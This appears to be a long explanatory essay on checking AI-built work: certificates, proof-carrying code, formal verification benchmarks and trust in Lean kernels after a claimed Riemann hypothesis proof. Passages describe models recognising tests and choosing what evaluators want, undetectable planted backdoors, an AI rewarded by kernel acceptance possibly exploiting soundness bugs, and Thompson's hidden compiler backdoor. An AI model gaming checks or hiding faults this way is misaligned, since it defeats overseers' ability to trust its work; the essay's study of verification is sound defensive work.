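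An AI explanation can also point people to evidence that they can check without relying on the explanation. When an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to examine its training data, where they found questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

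An intervention still relies on assumptions it doesn't test. To map the Texas representation, Lindsey's team trained a second model to imitate Claude with more readable parts, and the features they changed came from that model. They observed the effect on Claude itself, which is a good check, but anyone who repeats the experiment still has to assume that the change affected only what it was meant to.

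Changing one cause at a time can miss a cause that has a backup. Suppose the overtime model picks any claim that is scanned or exceeds 12 hours. Retyping the scanned 14-hour claim would leave it picked because of the hours, and reducing the hours would leave it picked because of the scan. Each test would suggest that the cause it changed does not matter. Changing both at once would show that either cause is enough, but testing every combination of 20 possible causes would take more than a million tests. A model may also have a rule that applies only in rare conditions that nobody thinks to test.

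An explanation can remain in doubt even when its prediction comes true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, NLA descriptions showed such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The signs became less common when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as one would expect if the model had suspected a test. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the signs would also become less common if the activations represented only how artificial the prompt looked, without any belief about being tested.

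A model may also treat the intervention as a test. Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into o3 instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, partly because a capable model might recognise such a statement as a test and act accordingly. In some of their examples, a model recognised the test and chose the option it thought the evaluators wanted.

These problems are worst for hidden goals. Researchers can test a method on a model in which they have planted a secret, because they know the right answer. If a model has developed a goal that nobody planted, researchers have no known answer to check the method's results against, and the developers may not know which intervention would reveal the goal.

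## Which AI-built products come with proofs of correctness that are easy to check?

Explanations of a model's behaviour are hard to check because nobody has a list of the true causes. Some AI-built products avoid this difficulty, because the producer can supply evidence that anyone can check without knowing how the producer works. Suppose a model answers that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both, and adds this equation:

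21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071

A person with a pocket calculator can confirm that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 462 and 1071. It divides both, because 462 is 22 × 21 and 1071 is 51 × 21. Any number that divides both must also divide 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071, which is 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21.

The multipliers 7 and −3 are a *certificate*, which is extra output that lets someone confirm an answer with a simple procedure, without trusting whoever produced it. It doesn't matter whether the model used Euclid's method of repeated division, guessed, or tried to deceive the clerk, because no wrong answer has a certificate that passes these checks. At worst, the model will fail to supply a valid certificate.

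### Algorithms that justify their answers

A *certifying algorithm* produces a certificate with every answer. In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues argue that only such algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks, and they count more than 100 of them.

Certificates are most useful for claims that something is impossible. Suppose the payroll company uses model A to assign staff to five night shifts, with at most one shift per person. A's output is a rota that fills four shifts and a claim that filling all five is impossible. The rota proves that four is possible but not that five is impossible, and trying every rota would take too long in a large company. But suppose A's output also includes the fact that three of the shifts need a forklift licence and only two employees have one. At least one of those shifts must then stay empty, so four is the maximum. McConnell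 and colleagues describe a general certificate of this sort for pairing problems. A user has to understand why the certificate proves the answer, but not the much harder theorem that one always exists.

Mehlhorn and a colleague, Näher, came to this view after an embarrassing bug. Their software library, LEDA, included a program that checked whether a network can be drawn without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, together with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The program used a well-known algorithm with a sound proof of correctness, but they had made a mistake in programming it, which took them some days to find. They changed the program so that when it answers "no", it also points to a part of the network that matches one of two small patterns known to be impossible to draw without crossings.

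Not every problem has a convenient certificate. In 2010 McConnell and colleagues knew of none for the minimum cut of a network, which is the set of links with the least total weight whose removal splits the network in two. They proved, however, that any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can have a certificate. This certificate consists of the program and the proof, so it is only as easy to check as the proof is.

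### Checking without a certificate

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a different approach, *program checking*, which works on programs that give only an answer. Their checker may run the untrusted program again on other inputs. The checker almost certainly accepts if the program is correct on every input, and almost certainly rejects if the answer being checked is wrong.

This can work, despite its resemblance to the self-grading that failed for model B, because the checker tests the program on questions with known answers. One of Blum and Kannan's examples is a program that decides whether two networks, G and H, are the same apart from the labels on their points. If they are the same, the program can supply the matching of points, which is easy to check, as a grant abstract on Grantome notes. If the program answers "different", the checker picks G or H at random, shuffles its labels,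 and asks the program whether the result is the same as G. If G and H differ, a correct program always gives the right answer. But if they are the same, a shuffled copy of G looks exactly like a shuffled copy of H, so the program has only a 50% chance of giving the answer the checker expects. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million, whatever method it uses. Interactive proofs use the same idea to let a checker with limited computing power test the claims of a powerful prover.

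Rūsiņš Freivalds found an even simpler random test in 1977, for multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Neural networks do this constantly. Suppose a program reports that A × B = C, where

| A | B | Reported C |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 51 |

The last number in C should be 50. The checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, *x*, and compares A(B*x*) with C*x*, which avoids multiplying A by B again. If *x* is (1, 0), both equal (19, 43) and the checker misses the error. If *x* is (0, 1), A(B*x*) is (22, 50) but C*x* is (22, 51), so the checker detects it. Two of the four possible choices of *x* reveal the mistake.

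The test always passes a correct product and catches a wrong one at least half the time, even when the matrices are very large. If an entry in C is wrong, changing the random choice for its column from 0 to 1, with the other choices fixed, changes the difference between the two results in that row. The difference can therefore be zero for at most one of the two values. The chance that a wrong product passes *k* independent rounds is at most 1/2^*k*, which for 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576.

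If the matrices have 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method of multiplying A and B takes a billion multiplications of single numbers, while 20 rounds of the test take about 60 million. But the choices of *x* must be unpredictable, because a dishonest producer that knew all 20 in advance could construct a wrong matrix of this size that passed every round. The company therefore shouldn't let model A write the random number generator as well.

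### Programs that carry a safety proof

A certificate for one answer has to be produced and checked again for the next. Proof-carrying code instead covers every run of a program. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed it as a way for an operating system to accept fast code from strangers. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, sets out the procedure:

1. The person who will run the code publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may read.
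2. The producer writes the program and a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's software works out, from the code it received, a logical statement that is true only if the code is safe. A simple validator confirms that the proof establishes this statement.
4. The program runs at full speed, with no further safety checks.

Because the recipient derives the statement to be proved from the actual code, a proof about a different program won't pass. If someone alters both the code and the proof and they still pass, the altered code is also safe. The recipient has to trust only the validator and the policy. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a later system in which the recipient had to trust fewer than 2,700 lines of code in total.

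The proof covers only what the policy requires. One of Necula's examples is a hand-written machine-code routine that adds up a list of numbers. The policy requires the routine to read memory properly and return a whole number, but it doesn't require that number to be the correct sum, so a routine that always returned zero would pass.

### What AI-built products can be certified?

The clearest recent success for certificates is the factorisation of RSA-896, a 270-digit number from a public code-breaking challenge. Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to split it into two 135-digit factors on 19 September 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that this was the second such record in 16 days. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude had adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and that the search took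 ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing.

Readers can check the factorization of RSA-896 without reviewing Claude's code. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints both factors, and an ordinary computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second to confirm that they are factors. A separate quick test shows whether they are prime. A reader can even check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391, though this match alone proves little.

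Other products are harder to certify.

| AI-built product | What a certificate can show | Typical size of the certificate | What people still have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | The factors multiply to give the number | About as long as the number | The multiplication program works |
| New algorithm | A particular answer is right, or a formula holds for all inputs | A few numbers to many pages of algebra | It is fast enough on real machines |
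| Formal proof | The theorem follows from the axioms | Often much longer than a proof written for people | The proof checker works, and the formal statement means what people think |
| Program with a specification | The program meets the specification on every permitted input | Often longer than the program | The specification, the compiler and the hardware are right |
| Chip design | The circuit computes the same function as a reference design | From short to many gigabytes | The reference design is right, and the factory builds the chip correctly |
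| Small neural network | The output stays within bounds over a stated range of inputs | Can double with each added unit | The range covers real inputs, and rounding does no harm |
| Large trained model | A particular model produced a particular output | Usually much smaller than the computation | The output is right and safe |

A new algorithm may consist of formulas that anyone can verify for every possible input by expanding the brackets and comparing terms. One example is a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The software that must be trusted to check a formal proof can also be fairly small. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Leo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, says that people who rely on a Lean proof need to trust only Lean's kernel, which checks each step. Lean's public leaderboard for hard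 mathematics problems can therefore accept solutions automatically.

A certificate that a chip design is correct can be very long. A single input can prove that a circuit differs from its reference design, but to prove that the two never differ, a solver may have to record how it ruled out an enormous number of possibilities. Manufacturers have good reason to want such proofs, because a faulty lookup table once made a version of Intel's Pentium processor divide some numbers incorrectly.

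### Why large models resist certification

Exact analysis of a neural network runs into the same growth. Consider a toy network with one input, *x*, between 0 and 1, and two internal units:

output = max(0, 2*x* − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2*x*)

A fast method bounds each unit between 0 and 1, and so bounds the output at 2. This bound is correct but too cautious, because the units are never positive together and the output never exceeds 1. One can prove the tighter bound by treating *x* below 0.5 and *x* above 0.5 as separate cases. Each unit of this kind is either on or off, so *n* units can require up to 2^*n* cases. Fifty units can require more than a million billion, and large language models have vastly more units than that. Good solvers skip most cases, but no known exact method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case.

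Faster computers wouldn't solve the other two problems. First, there is no agreed specification for a general assistant. "Never pay an employee less than the tax rules require" can be made exact, at least in principle, but "never give harmful advice" can't, because people disagree about what counts as harm, which often depends on who is asking. Second, the range of inputs is open-ended. A proof that a network recognises a stop sign despite small changes to one photograph covers only that photograph and those changes, while a language model has to handle any text anyone might write.

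People can certify narrower facts about large models. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a provider produced an output using the agreed weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Such proofs would catch a provider that secretly substituted a cheaper model. Some of the other checks rely on a second party and fail if that party colludes with the provider. Even a perfect proof would show only which model wrote the answer, so a customer could be certain that B passed the payroll program and still not know whether the program was sound.

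If a developer cannot prove that a model is safe, an auditor may be unable to find even a fault that somebody planted in it. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can train a model with a backdoor that is infeasible to detect. The model behaves normally until somebody uses a secret key to alter an input slightly, and then it produces whatever output the developer wants.

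A model can contain a hidden test that only specially marked inputs pass, and finding such an input without the secret key is about as hard as forging a digital signature. An auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs therefore has no efficient way to tell the model from one without the test. For some simple types of model, this is true even if the auditor can inspect the weights and the training data.

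The theorem undermines the inference from a clean audit to a clean model when the developer may be dishonest. It doesn't show that any real model contains such a planted fault, or that accidental faults are equally well hidden. It also doesn't rule out disabling a fault without finding it, for instance by retraining the model or altering its inputs. A developer could still rule out planted faults by supplying a valid proof that covers every input, but nobody knows how to produce one for large models.

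### How often can AI prove its own work?

AI systems have become fairly good at writing programs with proofs when given a specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked general-purpose language models to write code that provably met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, 44% in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean. On an older Dafny test, where the model only adds hints for the verifier to existing code and specifications, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. These figures are from September 2025, so current models probably do better.

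Even with a 27% success rate, a model can produce reliable programs, because the verifier rejects the failures. If attempts were independent, ten tries would produce a verified program about 96% of the time, and it would meet its specification just as surely as one verified on the first try. Real attempts are not independent, since a model fails on some problems every time. Retrying is much more dangerous with an AI reviewer that makes mistakes. If B has an independent 10% chance of passing each faulty program, a model that submits ten of them has a 65% chance of getting at least one past B. Proof checkers are therefore designed to be *sound*, which means that they never accept a proof of a false statement.

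Success rates fall sharply when the AI has to work from an ordinary description and write the specification too. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) compares three results on competition-style problems in Rust. The paper's system, which ran Claude Opus 4.7 through several specialised steps, succeeded in 535 of 6,870 attempts, or 7.8%. Earlier published results were 5.5% for GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for Opus 4.7 in a single attempt. The systems had different budgets and chances to repair their work, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but all three are low.

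A high verification rate can also be weak evidence that programs are correct. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing method in which a model writes Dafny code that is then translated into Python. On a standard set of simple problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no *postcondition*, a statement of what must be true of the result. Dafny had confirmed basic properties, such as that the programs would finish, and had assumed the example answers instead of proving them. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification. This figure slightly undercounts the good postconditions, because a postcondition can be good without referring to such a definition.

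Postconditions can also be too weak. In one of their illustrations, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets that specification. Their system required every program to refer to its specification, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests, depending on the benchmark. Many of the faults were presumably in the AI-written specifications, although a failed test can have other causes.

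Researchers have also trained models to prove individual answers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues used the greatest-common-divisor problem that opens this section. A small language model learned to give the right answer almost every time, but without a certificate. After training on examples of valid certificates, it proved about 60% of its answers, and rewarding it whenever the checker accepted raised this to 78%. Showing it the intermediate steps of Euclid's method worked best, at 96%. A user can rely on any answer whose certificate passes the check, without knowing the model's average accuracy. Answers without a valid certificate may well be right, but the user has no more reason to trust them than an ordinary model's answers.

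### Should powerful AI need a proof of safety?

Some researchers want to make such proofs a condition for using powerful AI. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that hardware should refuse to run code without a proof that it meets human requirements, which extends Necula's idea from memory safety to safety in general. Because they expect little can be proved about a large neural network directly, they would have AI extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program that a verifier can check. Tegmark later worked on the vericoding benchmark, which measures part of the skill this would require.

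*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, describes a broader version with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate. The certificate may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling out harm entirely.

The strength of these proposals is that a checker doesn't have to be as clever as the system it checks. An untrusted, very capable AI could write the program and the proof, and the proof would still be evidence that the program is correct even if the AI wanted to deceive us. None of the AI reviewers and auditors discussed so far provides this assurance.

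Critics doubt that the guarantee would cover the dangers people care about most. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that their value in the physical world depends on how well those symbols describe it. For example, a proof could show that a machine that makes DNA to order never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens. Proving that it never makes anything harmful would require a model of how an arbitrary sequence affects the human body, and biologists have nothing close to one. If an AI wrote that model, people would have to check it too.

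Supporters can reply that a model of the world doesn't have to be complete. Engineers design bridges with simplified physics and a margin for error. People can also examine an explicit model piece by piece, which they cannot do with billions of weights. This is a good answer for bridges, where experience has shown how large the margin should be. It is weaker for an AI that searches for unusual plans, because the search is likely to find situations where the simplified model is wrong.

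I think the critics are right about general guarantees of safety, at least for now, but proofs can still be very useful at the points where an AI acts. Suppose every payment the payroll system makes must pass through a short program that blocks amounts over £10,000 and accounts not on the staff list. An engineer could prove that this program enforces both rules, and the proof would hold whatever model proposed the payments. The program would not stop a model from underpaying everyone by 1%, or protect the company if somebody could add a false name to the staff list. The company would have to anticipate such problems and add rules for them.

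## What does trust in a computer-checked proof rest on?

A proof that a payment program blocks amounts over £10,000 might fill a few pages. AI systems now also write proofs that are millions of lines long. Nobody will ever read these in full, but mathematicians accept them because software called a *proof assistant* has checked every step.

### A large author and a small checker

Mathematicians mostly use the proof assistant Lean, which handles a proof in three stages:

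1. An author, who may be a person or an AI, writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language. The author can call on *tactics*, small programs that search for the routine parts.
2. Software called the elaborator expands this into a full proof, which records every step.
3. The *kernel* goes through the full proof and accepts it only if every step follows the kernel's rules.

Nobody has to trust the author, the tactics or the elaborator, because the kernel checks every step of the proof. Suppose a proof has established A and "if A then B". One of the rules allows the next step to conclude B. If the author writes C instead, the kernel compares C with B symbol by symbol and rejects the proof. This check doesn't depend on what A and B mean or why the author wanted B. Finding a proof of a hard theorem may take great intelligence, but checking each step is routine, and a longer proof only adds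 more steps to check.

A simple program can therefore check the work of a far more capable author, however persuasive that author is. The untrusted software does have errors. Lean's release notes for August 2026 describe a tactic that could treat two forms of the same number as different values. In one case this produced a bad proof, which the kernel rejected.

The same design works at any scale. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which Claude had written 13 million lines in 11 days.

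### Seventeen million lines and no paper

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that every zero of this function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he posted a four-page note and the Lean source code, but no paper. The code runs to 17 million lines. Written versions came to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Reading that many pages at 100 a day would take almost seven years.

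Eight days earlier the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published a guide to judging such code, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It poses four questions:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem that people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

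Matching the statement can be hard when it depends on thousands of lines of new definitions. Here it was easy, because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a short definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. In words, it is:

*For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.*

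The formula uses *n* + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files of the project without an error, as Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Sutherland also confirmed that the project's copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte. Compiling a project this large takes an unusually powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A check is less independent when it runs on the author's hardware instead of the checker's. Dozens of people reported compiling the Riemann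 proof within a day.

Code can compile without proving the intended theorem. An author could redefine a symbol somewhere in the 17 million lines so that the final theorem looks right but is trivial, or declare the desired result as an axiom, which a kernel accepts without proof. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that contained only the theorem's statement and depended only on Mathlib. Two tools compared this file with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves, including every definition behind it, and found an exact match. The proof also uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

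Sutherland ran several kernels to guard against kernel bugs. Lean first exported the finished proof as a data file of about 62 gigabytes, which cannot run programs that interfere with the checking, as Lean source code could while it compiles. The table gives the results at 22:05 UTC on the day of the announcement. A thread is one of several streams of work that a computer runs at the same time.

| Kernel | What it checked | Result |
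|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | The compiled files, one by one | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda, written in Rust | The exported proof | Accepted it in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, written in Lean | The exported proof | Accepted it in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, written in Lean | The compiled files, one by one | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only with a higher limit on computing steps |
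| Lean's own kernel | The exported proof | Still running |

Older copies of con-leche and a related kernel, con-ron, neither accepted nor rejected the proof because it used a type of definition they did not support. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that con-leche, con-ron, Lean's own kernel and several others had accepted the exported proof. The communities certified that both the statement and the proof are correct.

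A fault from earlier that autumn shows why the export was useful. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, showed Lean putting the blue ticks of a checked result on a short, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was outside the kernel, in a routine that cuts up text. It affected every stable version of Lean up to and including 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. But nanoda is a separate program written in another language, and Sutherland's instructions build con-leche with Lean 4.36.0, which includes the fix.

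### Claude on both sides of the check

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude operate a computer. Claude had also helped find the proof, and had written con-leche under close human supervision. This looks circular, as if Claude were checking its own work.

No verdict depended on Claude's judgement, so its involvement matters less than it seems to. Claude Code started the kernels and recorded their output. If it had recorded an acceptance when nanoda had rejected the proof, anyone who ran nanoda again would have found out. Sutherland published the exported proof, the commands, and a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Repeating the con-leche check takes under four minutes on a machine with 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory, and it requires no knowledge of number theory. In the Hugging Face investigation, by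 contrast, nobody could run a program to settle whether Sol had read a transcript correctly.

A repeatable check is useful only if somebody repeats it. The communities reported dozens of separate compilations, all producing the same exported file, but they did not say how many separate kernel runs there were and pointed readers to Sutherland's page for the details. A sceptic should want a person to run nanoda or Lean's own kernel at least once.

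### A false proof that passed two kernels

In July 2026 two kernels accepted the same false proof about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) attributes this to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel lacked one check. The copy of nanoda made that check but lacked another, a bug its developers had recently fixed. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's because its author had carried over that part of Lean's design.

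Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. A contradiction is the worst thing a kernel can accept, because every statement follows from it. If P is true, then "P or Q" is true for any Q. If P is also false, then Q must be true. So a single bug that lets an author prove both P and "not P" also lets them prove any Q, which makes the kernel *unsound* for every theorem.

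Two kernels with unrelated bugs protect very well against honest mistakes, because a mistaken proof is very unlikely to get past both by chance. But an author who is looking for a way through needs only a usable bug in each kernel and a proof that exploits both. According to Lean's release notes, a proof could combine the July bug with an unrelated one in another checker.

An AI system rewarded whenever a kernel accepts its proof may behave like such an author, even if nobody intended it to. Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Lean's manual now puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same class as deliberately malicious ones and recommends checking them with several kernels.

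### Has a second kernel ever caught anything?

The usual argument for using several kernels, which Lean's developers made in a June 2026 presentation, is that a disagreement between them exposes a bug that no single kernel would catch. In the Collatz case, the kernels agreed. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. On this view, an independent checker is a constant burden and still fails when the kernel does.

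Paulson is referring to the burden of storing every step of a proof, which a second kernel needs to recheck it. In an older design by Robin Milner, the programming language lets only the kernel create objects of type "theorem". Any theorem must therefore have come from the kernel's rules, so the steps don't need to be stored.

Paulson also thinks Lean's kernel does too much. The July bug was in the kernel's built-in support for a complicated type of definition. Isabelle's developers construct such definitions outside the kernel, from a few simple principles. This work is tedious, but a mistake in it can't make a false statement provable. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, though fewer than certain other systems.

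De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to attack Lean's kernel and found several more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. At least one was a soundness bug that Lean's own kernel would have missed even when checking an exported proof, according to the August release notes, and Paulson had never seen such a case before.

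Selsam kept looking, and Lean's release notes for September 2026 describe three more ways to prove a contradiction. This time the results were mixed.

| Bug | What happened with nanoda |
|---|---|
| Collatz bug, July | The current version did not have the bug, but a week-old copy accepted the proof because of its own bug |
| Further kernel bugs, by 1 August | Caught every one |
| First kernel bug in the September notes | Caught both of the false proofs that an OpenAI agent built |
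| Second kernel bug in the September notes | Accepted the false proof |
| Memory bug in the September notes | Unaffected, because nanoda does not use Lean's runtime software |

A second kernel does catch errors, but de Moura's claim that it caught "all" of them held only until the next round of attacks. By the time Sutherland checked the Riemann proof, Lean had fixed the bug that let the same false proof through both kernels. The notes for Lean 4.33.1 already list the fix.

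Paulson's complaint about size still applies. A second kernel for Lean has to implement the same long list of rules, and two programmers may both get a difficult rule wrong, as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment did with angles. But size mainly helps an attacker, who has more places to look for bugs. All three bugs in the September notes needed a deliberately constructed input, so they cast little doubt on proofs people wrote in the ordinary way.

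### Does formal checking only hide the regress?

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) replied that each checker must itself be checked, and that formal checking only hides this regress behind layers of software. They argue that a reader who accepts one of the Lean-checked papers must trust the language model's reasoning, its translation into Lean, the compiler, and the people who wrote the kernel.

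Nobody has to trust the language model's reasoning, or its translation of the proof, because the kernel rejects a bad step wherever it came from. The translation of the statement does have to be right, but it is much shorter than the translation of the proof.

Some of their evidence is also weak. They cite OpenAI's withdrawal of several papers as a sign that the process is fragile, but Buzzard notes that the three papers retracted over a sign error had no Lean code. They blame nanoda's failure in the Collatz case on "shared architectural blind spots", but de Moura found two unrelated bugs. That description would fit the second kernel bug in the September notes better.

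In 1984 Ken Thompson pointed out that reading a program's source code can't establish that the program is safe, because the compiler that turns it into a running program may have added something. The same is true of kernels, the programs that check proofs. The practical answer is to use kernels that depend on different compilers. Lean's developers had the kernel con-leche translated into Rust for this reason, producing con-ron (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A fault in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's. This approach still assumes that separately built tools will not all fail on the same false proof. People can test that assumption by giving the tools false proofs, and Lean's developers keep the Collatz exploit as a test for new kernels.

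DeMillo and Lipton also warn that if a false result enters a shared library unnoticed, anything can be proved from it, and thousands of later theorems may depend on it. This would be a serious danger if kernels relied on earlier verdicts, but a kernel can recheck everything from the axioms up, and con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. After fixing a bug, people can rerun all the old proofs to see which fail. They have no comparable way to find every published paper that relies on a mistaken one.

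That reply depends on rechecking continuing to require little computation. De Moura warns that the present method does not scale to the largest projects. One project already exceeds 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician who believes results checked in Lean, calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). That is accurate for nearly everyone who now believes the Riemann hypothesis, since they have read that the kernels accepted the proof but have not run one themselves. However, anyone with a large enough computer can test this authority by running a kernel on the proof, without asking Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude.

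DeMillo and Lipton mainly object that an unreadable proof gives people no understanding, and they have a good case on this point. Mathematicians may need years to extract the ideas from Alpöge's code. But people can have excellent grounds for believing a theorem long before anyone can explain why it is true.

### What people still have to trust

Lean's manual lists the assumptions that remain after its most thorough check. The documentation for *Comparator*, Lean's tool for matching a proof with its statement, adds the operating system and the hardware. Together, these assumptions make up the trusted base.

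| Part of the trusted base | What has to be true | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Lean's rules never lead to a contradiction | Mathematicians have related them to set theory |
| Kernels | No false proof gets past every kernel used | Different people write kernels, and attack them |
| Compiler and runtime | The running kernel does what its source code specifies | Kernels in different programming languages |
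| Surrounding tools | The tools that isolate the code, export the proof and compare the statements work correctly | A second comparison tool and published files |
| Operating system and hardware | The computer carries out its instructions correctly | Repeating the check on other machines |
| Statement | The formal statement means what people think it means | Experts read it and its definitions |

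Some of these assumptions have already failed in small ways. Old versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, have bugs that could in rare cases make Lean accept a false statement. Since September 2026, Lean's developers have required a newer version by default.

Extra kernels help because a false proof has to pass all of them, so only one has to be correct. But all of Lean's kernels apply the same logic, so if that logic contained a contradiction, they could all follow its rules correctly and still accept a false theorem. As evidence that it doesn't, Hales describes a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate a close relative of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that logic would then also be a contradiction in the extended set theory. Mathematicians have worked with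 set theory for more than a century, so the assumption that it has no contradictions is much older and better tested than any AI system.

Extra kernels don't help check the statement either, since they would all accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so somebody has to read the statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, that means reading the short definition above and the Mathlib definitions it relies on, such as that of the zeta function, rather than 17 million lines.

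## Can a proof checker be trusted if an AI wrote it?

Claude wrote con-leche, one of the kernels that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even a reader who found no mistakes in its source code could not be sure that the kernel works correctly, because the compiler could have changed what the program does.

### A fault that leaves no trace in the source code

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the printed version of a Turing Award lecture, builds up to such a change in three stages.

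A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, including any amount of extra text it carries.

The next stage concerns compilers that compile themselves. Suppose programmers want the C compiler, which is a C program, to accept "\v" as the code for a vertical tab. They must first write the tab's number, 11, into the compiler's source code. After compiling that version, they can replace the 11 with "\v", because the compiled program already contains the number. Each compiler then builds the number into the next one, although it no longer appears in the source.

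Thompson used the same trick to hide an attack. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program of the UNIX operating system, it added a secret password that always worked. A second change made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source code. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete both changes from the source. Anyone reading the source would find nothing wrong, but the compiled compiler would put both changes back whenever somebody used it to rebuild the compiler. Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* recounts that Thompson tried this on a real victim, who noticed nothing even when inspecting the machine code, because the compiler had also tampered with the inspection tool.

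A compiler altered in this way could make every kernel it built accept one particular false theorem, even if somebody had proved the kernel's source code correct. A more ordinary danger is an accidental compiler bug, which could also let a false proof through.

### Compiling the compiler twice

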